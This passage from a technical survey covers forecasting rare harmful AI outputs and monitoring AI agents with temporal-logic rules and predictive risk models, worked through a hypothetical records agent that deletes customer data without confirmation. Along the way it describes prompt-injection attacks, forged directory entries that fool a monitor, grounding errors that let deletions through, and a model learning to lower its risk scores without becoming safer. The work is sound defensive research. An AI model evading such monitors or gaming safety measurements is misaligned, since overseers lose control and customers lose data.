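| Aggregate risk, harmful information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The worst-query forecasts for harmful information were still within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion rarely changes a decision. Larger tests reduced the average error from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

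Underestimating risk is worse for safety than overestimating it. The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare these rates with the 50% they expect from an unbiased method. But ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. The highest score among n random queries exceeds ψ(n) 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of ψ(n) would underestimate the worst-query risk more often than not.

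The straight line does better than that because it tends to be too steep. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, when the tail is straight, ten-point forecasts are too high on average. With 44 test queries and 891 later ones, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from about 2.7 times that many later queries. This error is in the safe direction, but its size depends on the number of points and how far ahead the forecast reaches, so it isn't a reliable safety margin.

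A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful answers, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those containing a key term. The method's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the test as the forecast. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases. This experiment is better evidence of practical value, although its deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

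### Forecasts without extrapolation

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They then forecast the worst of n unseen queries without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds τ, for example, the chance that 1,000 new queries include such a query is 63%.

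They tried this on the reworded requests from the previous section, using 30% as the test set and treating the rest as unseen queries. The forecasts closely matched the results at several thresholds. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both sets.

The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the worst query in the test. If no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Angell and colleagues suggest their estimates could improve the straight-line method, but they do not test the combination.

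### When the line is wrong

A forecast from a line fitted to only ten points depends a lot on chance. When Jones and colleagues averaged their behaviour-frequency forecasts over 1,000 random test sets, the error fell by about half, but a company usually has only one test set. In the worked example, the line gives a worst-query risk of about 10% for 20,000 queries. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that a typical error would change that forecast to about 1% or 31%, even if the tail were perfectly straight. Fitting more points reduces the noise but brings in more ordinary queries, which may not lie on the same line.

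The tail may also curve beyond the range tested. The forecast will be too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. Extreme value theory does not rule this out, because it describes behavior in the limit, and 1,000 queries may be far from it.

A more serious problem is a rare kind of failure that the test doesn't contain. Suppose that, alongside the queries in the worked example, one query in 10,000 is of a kind that the model fails on 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries will miss this kind about nine times out of ten. When it does, the line will still forecast 19% for the worst of 100,000 queries, even though those 100,000 will include about ten of the missing kind and the model will fail on about nine of them. Fitting the line better would not help, because the test contains no information about these queries.

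Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's response began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The behaviour is narrow, but the result is a reason not to rely on the 34% underestimation rate found on model-written prompts.

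All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ enormously in their rarest queries, so an overall match is not enough. If a company can argue that high-scoring queries are at most three times as common in real use as in testing, it can account for the difference by forecasting for three times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 19% to 27%. But the company needs evidence for the factor of three, and attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

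Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores fall closer to a line. Their main method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model could learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

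### Forecasting whole sessions

Since a session with the records agent has no single query to hold fixed, the tester can fix a *starting point*, which consists of the customer's first message, the state of the account and the simulated customer's goal. The elicitation probability is then the chance that a session from that starting point contains the target event. It depends on the customer's replies and the tools' results as well as on the agent's choices.

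This probability is much harder to measure than the chance of a fixed sentence, which a tester can calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers. A deletion can happen in many ways, so the tester would have to run many complete sessions. If a starting point has an elicitation probability of 0.06%, like the tenth-highest query in the worked example, 100 sessions will show no deletion 94% of the time. An estimate of zero gives a score of minus infinity, which cannot be used to fit a line. Measuring 0.06% to within 10% would take about 160,000 sessions from that one starting point, unless importance sampling or splitting reduced the number.

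A graded measure of how badly a session went would give more information than a yes-or-no result. Such a measure would also help when the agent always chooses its most likely answer, as the models did in Eshra and colleagues' tests, because each query's elicitation probability is then either 0 or 1. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the straight-line method to a small program that moves through a grid while avoiding traps. They scored each layout by how far the program's expected result fell short of the best possible one. Only about one layout in 670 had many traps, so most test sets of 96 layouts contained none, and the forecasts were often too low.

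The records agent has no obvious equivalent of that score. As with splitting, the tester could instead forecast unconfirmed attempts and separately measure how often the database allows them to succeed.

The company also needs the expected number of deletions, which separates the tolerated rate from the feared rate much better than the aggregate risk does. In a month of 1,000,000 independent sessions, the aggregate risk, or the chance of at least one deletion, is 63% at the tolerated rate and 99.995% at the feared rate. Over a year, it is above 99.99% at both. The tester can calculate the expected number by adding up the forecast elicitation probabilities. But forecasting a million sessions from 1,000 starting points means extrapolating by a factor of 1,000, which is about the limit of what Jones and colleagues tested, and they tested it on single answers rather than whole sessions.

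## Checking written rules while the agent acts

Tests and forecasts only estimate how often the records agent will delete a record without confirmation. To stop it from doing so, the company can have a program check every tool call before it runs. In *runtime verification*, engineers write a requirement as a temporal rule in a formal logic, and software turns the rule into a monitor that reads events one at a time.

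### From a rule to a monitor

Temporal logic adds words about order to ordinary logic. "Always A" means that A holds at every event, and "eventually A" means that A holds now or at some later event. "A since B" means that B has happened and A has held at every event after it. The records agent's rule is

always, for every record r: delete(r) → [not revoke(r)] since confirm(r).

In words, whenever the agent deletes a record, the customer must already have confirmed that deletion and must not have revoked the confirmation.

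The monitor doesn't need to store the whole session. It keeps a list of records with a valid confirmation. The event confirm(r) adds r to the list and revoke(r) removes it. If delete(r) arrives when r is not on the list, the agent has broken the rule. Here is the monitor's output for a session with three events:

| Event | Records on the list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| confirm(17) | 17 | Undecided |
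| lookup(42) | 17 | Undecided |
| delete(42) | 17 | Violated |

"Undecided" means that the rest of the session could still satisfy or break the rule. After delete(42), the agent cannot undo the violation, so the verdict is final. If the third event had been delete(17), the verdict would have stayed undecided, because a later deletion could still break the rule. Only the end of the session can confirm that this rule was satisfied. By contrast, a rule that the agent must check the customer's identity at some point is permanently satisfied at the first check, and is broken only if the session ends without one.

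Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart developed this scheme of provisional and final verdicts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version with four verdicts. It splits "undecided" in two, depending on whether the agent would be in breach if the session stopped at that moment.

Rules like these refer to actions, so they still work when a model words its answers differently each time. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a small demonstration in which one agent passes greetings to another. One rule requires the second agent to greet the user and then immediately hand control back. The agents broke no rules in ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they broke rules in some runs when a much smaller model ran two of the three agents. A company could run the same check whenever it changes the model behind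 its agent.

### Which rules a monitor can decide and enforce

Every violation of a *safety* rule, such as the deletion rule, happens at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. A *liveness* rule requires something to happen eventually, such as "after each deletion, the agent sends the customer a receipt". Even if 1,000 calls pass without a receipt, the next call could still send one. In a session that never ended, a monitor could therefore never report a violation of this rule. It could never report success either, because another deletion might always follow. A rule that never allows a final verdict is not *monitorable*. Real sessions do end, so a monitor can check for missing receipts then, but by then it can only report them.

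The usual remedy is to add a deadline, such as "within ten minutes" or "in the next three calls", which turns the receipt rule into a safety rule. A deadline in minutes requires a timer, since a monitor that runs only when an event arrives would not detect that nothing had happened.

Schneider (2000) showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety rules. Halting an agent can prevent a deletion, but it can't make the agent produce a receipt. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built, can do slightly more. If a rule requires a particular call next, it prompts the agent to make that call and rejects any other, but the agent can still end the session without complying.

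### Rules about particular records, and rules that count

The simplest temporal logics use plain yes-or-no facts, such as "a confirmation happened". A rule written this way would accept the session in the table because a confirmation came before the deletion, even though the confirmation was for record 17 and the agent deleted record 42. Engineers could write a separate rule for every record, but they would have to keep adding rules as new customers arrive. *First-order* logic adds variables and the phrase "for every r", so one rule can cover all records.

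*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a first-order monitor called MonPoly, which also handles time limits. In one example, an agent may export data only if someone consented within the last 24 hours. MonPoly accepts an export made 12 hours after consent and reports a violation for one made 48 hours after.

Some rules require the monitor to count events. Another of their rules reports the third use of a device within six hours, and the records agent's company could use a similar limit to catch an agent that starts deleting in bulk. A limit on a proportion is harder to check because a program with a fixed number of states cannot store totals that grow indefinitely. For example, a monitor needs two such totals to check that no more than 1% of deletion attempts so far lacked confirmation. Xiao and colleagues keep totals in separate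 counters and give the rule only the result of a comparison, such as whether the count is above five.

The company's tolerated rate is a long-run average, so no rule about a single session can express it. Checking it requires statistics from many sessions. Ten deletions in the first 1,000 sessions would be alarming, but they would not strictly contradict a rate of one in a million, because enough later sessions without deletions could still bring the average down.

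### What to do about a violation

A monitor that detects an unconfirmed deletion can block the call, ask a person, have the system undo the deletion, or let a simpler controller take over, but any of these can come too late.

Blocking works only while the call is still pending. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that it prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- every route to the effect passes through a checkpoint;
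- the system checks and executes calls one at a time;
- the monitor rejects every unsafe call;
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor, reliably stops the call.

The records agent could easily break the second condition. If it handles several messages at once, a customer's revocation may arrive after the monitor has approved the deletion but before the database carries it out. The fourth condition requires the system to *fail closed*, so customers cannot delete anything while the monitor is down. If a company instead lets calls through during an outage, its service keeps running, but without the monitor's protection.

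If the monitor counts blocked attempts as deletions, a blocked attempt to delete record 42 permanently violates the rule above. The monitor would then reject every later call, even if the customer confirmed the deletion a minute afterwards. Ferrando solves this by judging each pending call against the effects that actually took place and logging blocked attempts separately.

Asking a person to approve an action works well in ambiguous cases, but people may stop reading requests that come too often, and experienced users of Anthropic's coding product often turn off individual approvals. A customer may also answer hours later, after the account has changed, so a confirmation should name the record it applies to and should expire.

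A deleted record can be restored only if a copy exists and someone notices the deletion in time. The engineer in session A had a backup, but at PocketOS the backups disappeared with the database. An email sent to the wrong customer cannot be undone.

The last option comes from control engineering. The *Simplex* design pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, and switches to the simple one while that one can still keep the system safe. *Shielding*, developed for machines that learn by trial and error, blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the learner in control. For the records agent, the simple controller might be a fixed menu that can look up records and pass other requests to staff. If the agent had already closed the account in session B, switching to the menu would not save the record, because the purge job would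 still run two weeks later. To prevent the purge, the menu would also need a way to reopen accounts.

### Enforcing rules in working agents

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is one of the better-known rule systems for language-model agents. Each rule has a trigger, such as a delete call, followed by a condition to check and an action to take if the condition holds. Most conditions concern the current situation, but some rules can refer to earlier events.

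*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls and is designed to check each call while the model is still writing it. One rule lets a customer-service agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C keeps a list of past calls, their results and relevant facts from the database. It turns the rule and the proposed call into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the call would break the rule. If so, the model has to write a different call. Agent-C can make an open model rewrite a single argument, but it has to request the whole call again from a closed model because the provider hides most token probabilities.

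Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench. It raised the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and the share for GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%. Open models averaged 37.8% with no protection, 73.8% with another model judging their output, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec themselves, and its developers might have got better results. Claude also completed more tasks with Agent-C, 75.2% compared with 71.8% without it. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for tasks completed by breaking a rule.

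Unlike the success rates in earlier sections, the 100% follows from the design, because a call that fails the check never runs. Testing millions more sessions would reveal a call that breaks the rules only if the software had a bug. But the figure measures compliance with the rules as someone wrote them in formulas, which may not fully match the policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier, without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. If the refund tool didn't check either, an agent could send refunds to a stranger's gift card and still score 100%.

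Enforcement can also reduce completed work less than other precautions do. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields. The written procedure forbids some of these tasks.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
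| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. In healthcare, ContrAgent reduced completed tasks from 90% to 83%. The agent there received a message explaining why ContrAgent had blocked its call and could have tried again, but it gave up.

### Replaying rules on recorded attacks

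Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested how well general rules work when not tailored to a task. They ran MonPoly on existing recordings from AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agent. The AgentDojo recordings contain *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in something the agent reads, such as an email. The STAC recordings are chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in harm.

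Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying data, removing a protection, paying money, sending information out, or changing a device or setting. At least one rule flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains. But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3% (interval 22% to 38%). At that rate, the monitor would flag 293,000 of the records agent's harmless sessions a month. The researchers consider the rules suitable for choosing sessions for human review, but not for blocking calls.

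The false alarms occur mostly because none of the 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user writes one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. The rule "pay only with approval" therefore amounts to "never pay", and a list of forbidden words would give the same results. In the banking tasks, where honest customers also make payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

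In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule flagged a violation before the final harmful call, which would have left time to intervene. But if a rule flags every payment, a legitimate payment may have triggered the early alarm.

Rules that use the history of the run did better. One reports a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's data, and another does the same for email addresses.

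| Rule | Successful attacks caught | Harmless runs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any message sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The 24.0% is a rough figure because it represents only six of 25 harmless runs. In 700 harmless banking runs that the researchers pooled from different models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it applies only to payments that the broader rule already reports. The 700 runs repeat about 25 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 700 different tasks would.

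Using the history creates a new weakness, because an attacker can write in it. The researchers added one line to each run that made the attacker look like a known contact. When that line had the format of a directory entry, the rule missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously caught and 99% of the email runs. They then changed the rule to trust a contact only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. After this change, the added lines had no effect, and the rule caught as many attacks as before without more false alarms. On recordings without such an attacker, the two versions gave identical results, so an ordinary test would not have shown that the original was unsafe. An attacker who controls the directory itself could still defeat the improved rule.

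Neither collection records the time of each event, so Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues wrote their own logs to test the 24-hour consent rule. The test shows that MonPoly can apply such a rule, but not how often it would catch a violation. The researchers propose recording 12 fields for every event, including the time, the approval it relies on, the state before and after, and how much to trust its source.

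Rules can work much better when they draw on better information about the task. When Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo recordings from 22 models, their rules cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and disrupted only 0.8% of harmless work. But the researchers took the list of legitimate recipients partly from each task's reference solution, which a company would not have for a real customer's request. Most of the remaining attacks involved no harmful tool call. Some, for example, only changed the agent's written answer.

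The quality of the rules can matter more than the logic. Both teams also tested their rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records. The five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks, and these caught 87.0% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe ones. Rules written for one benchmark's risks may do less well elsewhere, but the general rules' low score is not the limit of what written rules can catch.

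### Combining different kinds of monitor

One monitor may not have access to all the information a policy refers to. Ferrando combined two monitors on an agent for a simulated security team. The first checked that the agent had recent approval and a recent backup point before it repaired a system. The second checked outgoing reports for secrets and verified their destination. Six of the 34 test requests were unsafe. All six went through with no monitor, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. Neither monitor blocked a safe request. Ferrando chose the requests to exercise both monitors, so the result does not show how often a real agent would need them.

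A second test showed that a monitor's decisions depend heavily on the information it receives. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the events, the monitor allowed a report about one incident based on an approval for another. This is the same mistake as accepting a confirmation for record 17 when the agent deletes record 42. When the monitor received reports but not approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

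First-order temporal logic also cannot express some requirements. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) considers a military medical agent that must keep casualty records away from unauthorised computers. A record is at risk if any chain of open connections leads to such a computer. A fixed formula can follow chains up to a certain length, but no single formula works for networks of every size. The researchers therefore added a monitor that searches the network. Their system first tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. In each of two military settings, all nine scripted attacks succeeded without this protection and none succeeded with it, and the system refused none of the nine harmless runs.

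This approach could catch session B. Closing the account exposes the record to the purge job, so a rule could forbid any call that exposes an unconfirmed record to a process that deletes data. But, as with a tool simulator, this works only if the copy includes the purge job. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found similar gaps in their own system, where three tools could move records without triggering the relevant rule and a forged authorisation satisfied another.

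### When the log is wrong

A monitor's guarantee covers the events it receives, which may not match what happened. *Grounding*, the translation of raw text and tool calls into facts such as confirm(42), is usually the weakest step.

Suppose the records agent asks a customer about her old phone number and her old account in the same message. She replies, "Yes, get rid of the old one," meaning the phone number. The grounding program interprets this as consent to delete account 42 and sends confirm(42) to the monitor. The agent then calls delete(42), and the monitor allows the call because account 42 is on the list. The rule was correct, the monitor applied it correctly, and the log shows full compliance, but the customer has lost an account she had not agreed to delete.

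One of the STAC chains contains a similar error. The agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes data. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues use this chain as an example in which their monitor raised no alert because an approval came before the deletion. But their program recognises approvals by words in a tool's name, so it detected only a call to a tool with "confirm" in its name. Every STAC chain ends in a harmful action, so the monitor missed a harmful deletion.

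The program made mistakes even with tool names, which are fairly easy to classify. It fully matched the researchers' labels for 47 of 54 names. An earlier version searched for "ack" as a sign of approval and found it in the names of unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a related error raised the share of AgentDojo attacks caught from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Rules are harder to check when they depend on customers' messages. In τ-bench, the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded conversations and found a change in 88.7% of them, but explicit permission before the change in only 52.5%. In the 36% with a change but no detected permission, either the agent failed to ask or the search missed the customer's "yes". A monitor using the same search would have flagged all of these conversations.

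The accuracy of this step could determine the records agent's entire failure rate. Suppose 10,000 of the agent's million monthly sessions involve a request that might lead to a deletion, and the monitor works perfectly on the events it receives. If, in one of every 10,000 such sessions, the grounding program reports a confirmation that never happened and the agent acts on it, the agent makes one wrongful deletion a month, which is the tolerated rate. If this happens in one of every 1,000, the agent makes ten, which is the feared rate.

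This also makes testing easier. By the rule of three, the company needs about 30,000 independent, realistic deletion requests without an error to show that the error is rarer than one in 10,000, instead of 3 million ordinary sessions. This applies only to deletions that pass through the monitor, so it would not help with session B.

With the confirmation link suggested earlier, the company's own software would generate confirm(42), so no program would have to interpret free text. The agent's claim that the customer agreed should never count as a confirmation, and Ferrando makes the same point about approvals. A customer may still click without reading, but the company can test the wording of one page much more easily than it can test every possible conversation.

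### Turning a written policy into rules

Someone also has to write the rules, and companies usually have their policies in ordinary prose. Language models can produce a first draft, and Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate policies into Agent-C's language. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that models make this work easier but still make mistakes, so people need to check every rule before using it.

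Xiao and colleagues limit the errors the model can make by having it fill in templates from a fixed vocabulary. A second step translates each formula back into English for a person to review. The finished rules worked well on SOPBench. On recorded runs from 23 models, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% at worst. However, SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit trees of conditions, which are much easier to translate than a policy manual.

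The researchers wrote 37 rules based on the prose policies of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A monitor could check these rules using only tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the customer database. The records agent's policy would probably contain many such rules, for example that staff must approve deleting any account with an unpaid bill.

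A faithful translation can also produce rules that matter little. All three τ²-bench policies forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that τ²-bench scored as successful. A company that blocked every such call would disrupt nearly all its sessions without preventing any deletions, so someone has to decide which rules are worth enforcing.

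Translating a rule back into English for review may not reveal what the rule is missing. From the sentence "Customers must confirm before we delete their records", a model might write a rule that ignores revoked confirmations. Translated back, it would read "Each deletion follows the customer's confirmation", which sounds right. Short test sessions are a better check. If staff agree that the monitor must reject the sequence confirm(17), revoke(17), delete(17), the faulty rule fails the test because it allows the deletion.

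Engineers can check the monitor's software in a similar way. Ferrando compared his temporal monitor with a separately written program on all 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events, and the results matched at every step. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues ran their STAC rules through four monitors, and all four reported the same 347 chains. This is strong evidence that the software applies the formula correctly. But every program received the same formula and events, so the results would also have matched if the rule had left out revocation.

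## Predicting a violation before it happens

A rule monitor judges each call when the agent proposes it, when blocking it may be the only option left. It can also miss a violation when no single call looks dangerous. In session B, closing the account was permitted, and the purge job deleted the record two weeks later. Lin, Yu and colleagues, who developed the DreamGuard monitor in 2026, argue that many existing safeguards have this weakness because they assess only the current action.

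If the harm is irreversible, a response is only useful before it happens. A company that knows a session is becoming risky can copy the records that could be affected or ask an employee to check the agent's plan.

### Calculating risk from logs

One way to get an early warning is to turn past trajectories into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. It takes four steps:

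1. Choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a record is open and whether the agent is editing several records at once. Each combination of facts is a state.
2. Translate the logged sessions into sequences of states and count the moves between them. If the agent left state i a total of nᵢ times and went to state j on nᵢⱼ of them, the estimated transition probability is nᵢⱼ/nᵢ.
3. Mark the forbidden states and calculate the chance of ever reaching one from each of the other states.
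4. While the agent runs, look up the risk of its current state and intervene if it exceeds a threshold.

The third step is a form of *probabilistic model checking*. Let h(s) be the risk in state s. It is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 in a state that cannot lead to one. In every other state, it is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

h(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × h(s′).

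Suppose the records agent opens a record for editing in 5% of its sessions, or 50,000 a month. It moves from the "record open" state to the "bulk edit" state with probability 0.01, and otherwise finishes safely. In "bulk edit", it wrongly deletes a record with probability 0.02, and otherwise finishes safely. The risk of a wrongful deletion is 0.02 in "bulk edit" and 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 in "record open". On average, 500 sessions a month enter "bulk edit" and ten end in a wrongful deletion, which is the feared rate.

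With a threshold of 0.01, the monitor acts as soon as the agent enters "bulk edit". If the monitor responds by copying the records, the company makes 500 sets of copies a month and can undo all ten deletions. With a threshold of 0.0001, the monitor would act in all 50,000 sessions that open a record, without catching any more deletions. A threshold of 0.05 would give no warning.

The same equations work when the agent can return to an earlier state. Suppose half of all bulk edits return to "record open". If r is the risk in "record open" and b is the risk in "bulk edit", then r = 0.01b and b = 0.02 + 0.5r. Solving these gives b ≈ 0.0201, slightly higher than before because the agent sometimes gets another chance to make the mistake. Programs such as PRISM solve these equations for models with many states.

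### ProbGuard and AgentGuard

The AgentSpec group introduced a monitor of this kind, Pro2Guard, in August 2025 and later renamed it ProbGuard. Under one of its rules, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time has run out. ProbGuard can then warn the agent as it prepares to leave, before it breaks the rule.

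The developers tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o-mini. They learned a separate Markov chain for each task from 30 runs. When the risk exceeded the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Response | Acts when risk exceeds | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
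| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at a risk of 10% prevented most unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning it instead preserved about 80% of the completed tasks and prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs. These results are encouraging for an agent that is unsafe in 40% of runs. But the records agent would never have triggered even the strictest threshold tested, because its risk is only 2% in its most dangerous state before a deletion.

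ProbGuard's other tests used Apollo, a self-driving system without a language model, in a simulator. Many traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so that a missed deadline becomes a forbidden state. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. When it acted only on risks above 70%, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than a second ahead, and the monitor's calculation takes about 0.1 seconds. The earliest warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, required a threshold of 30%, at which ProbGuard also flagged every safe run.

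ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee that its calculated risk is close to the true risk, provided it has learned from enough runs. To get within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs per model, which is too few for the guarantee to apply, but they show how the monitor performs with little data. For the records agent, an error of 10 percentage points would be larger than any risk the company wants to detect.

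*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent works, so that the model can keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour. AgentGuard uses a *Markov decision process*, which separates the agent's choice of action from its uncertain result. In an example with RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, AgentGuard calculates the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of steps remaining. If that number is very high, RepairAgent may be stuck in a loop, and its operator could have AgentGuard stop it automatically.

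AgentGuard is a design with a working prototype. Koohestani reports no measurements of how accurate its predictions are, how early its warnings come or how much useful work its interventions would prevent. Some of its calculations also need careful interpretation, because the maximum chance of success assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action, and the maximum chance of danger assumes that it always chooses the worst. The figure for danger is a safe upper limit, but it may be close to 100% in every state if the agent is free to call the delete function at any time.

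### Prediction intervals calibrated on past runs

A Markov chain can give a precise but incorrect estimate of risk if the model is wrong. *Conformal prediction* allows for this by using the model's errors on past runs to calculate a bound that its error on the next run will probably not exceed.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this to temporal rules about measurable quantities, such as an aircraft's height. Signal temporal logic (STL) gives each run a margin. If the rule is to stay above 300 metres, a run whose lowest point is 360 metres has a margin of 60 metres, and a run that breaks the rule has a negative margin.

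A predictor, often a neural network, watches the start of a run and forecasts the rest, which gives a predicted margin. To calibrate it, engineers take k past runs that they did not use for training and subtract each actual margin from the predicted one. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and choose the error in position

⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong and the brackets mean rounding up. If that error is C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

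actual margin ≥ predicted margin − C.

This works because the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among all k + 1 errors. With 99 past runs and a δ of 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 40 metres and the predicted margin is 100 metres, the aircraft will stay at least 60 metres above its limit with 95% confidence. If the predicted margin is only 30 metres, there is no longer 95% confidence that the aircraft will stay above its limit, so the monitor gives a warning.

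Lindemann and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated F-16 and a self-driving car. It works with any predictor, even when the future depends on more than the current state, but it assumes that the past runs and the new run are independent and come from the same distribution. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops a version for cases where the distributions differ.

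For rare failures, the method needs about as much data as a plain test. If k is too small, the formula gives position k + 1, which is beyond the largest observed error, so C is infinite and the monitor gives no useful guarantee. For a δ of one in a million, this happens with fewer than 999,999 past runs. With exactly 999,999, C is the largest observed error.

The guarantee is also an average over all runs, so it may not hold for the dangerous ones. Suppose a predictor labels every session of the records agent "safe". The agent deletes a record in only one session in 100,000, so the predictor easily meets a guarantee of 99% accuracy without ever giving a warning. It could be wrong in all 500 bulk edits each month and still meet the guarantee, because they make up only 0.05% of sessions. The company could calibrate on bulk edits alone, but it would have to know in advance that those were the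 dangerous sessions.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* sets an upper limit on the risk without calculating the risk itself. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every forbidden state.
- In every permitted state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

The chance of ever reaching a forbidden state from state x is then at most B(x). If that chance is q and each run stops when it reaches a forbidden state, then B is eventually at least 1 in a fraction q of the runs, so its average over all runs is at least q. The third condition keeps this average from rising above B(x), so q is at most B(x).

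For the records agent, B could be 0.0002 in "record open", 0.02 in "bulk edit", 1 after a wrongful deletion and 0 after a safe finish. These values are the exact risks, but higher ones can also work. If B is 0.0006 in "record open" and 0.05 in "bulk edit", the certificate covers any version of the agent that enters "bulk edit" at most 1.2% of the time and makes a wrongful deletion in at most 5% of those cases.

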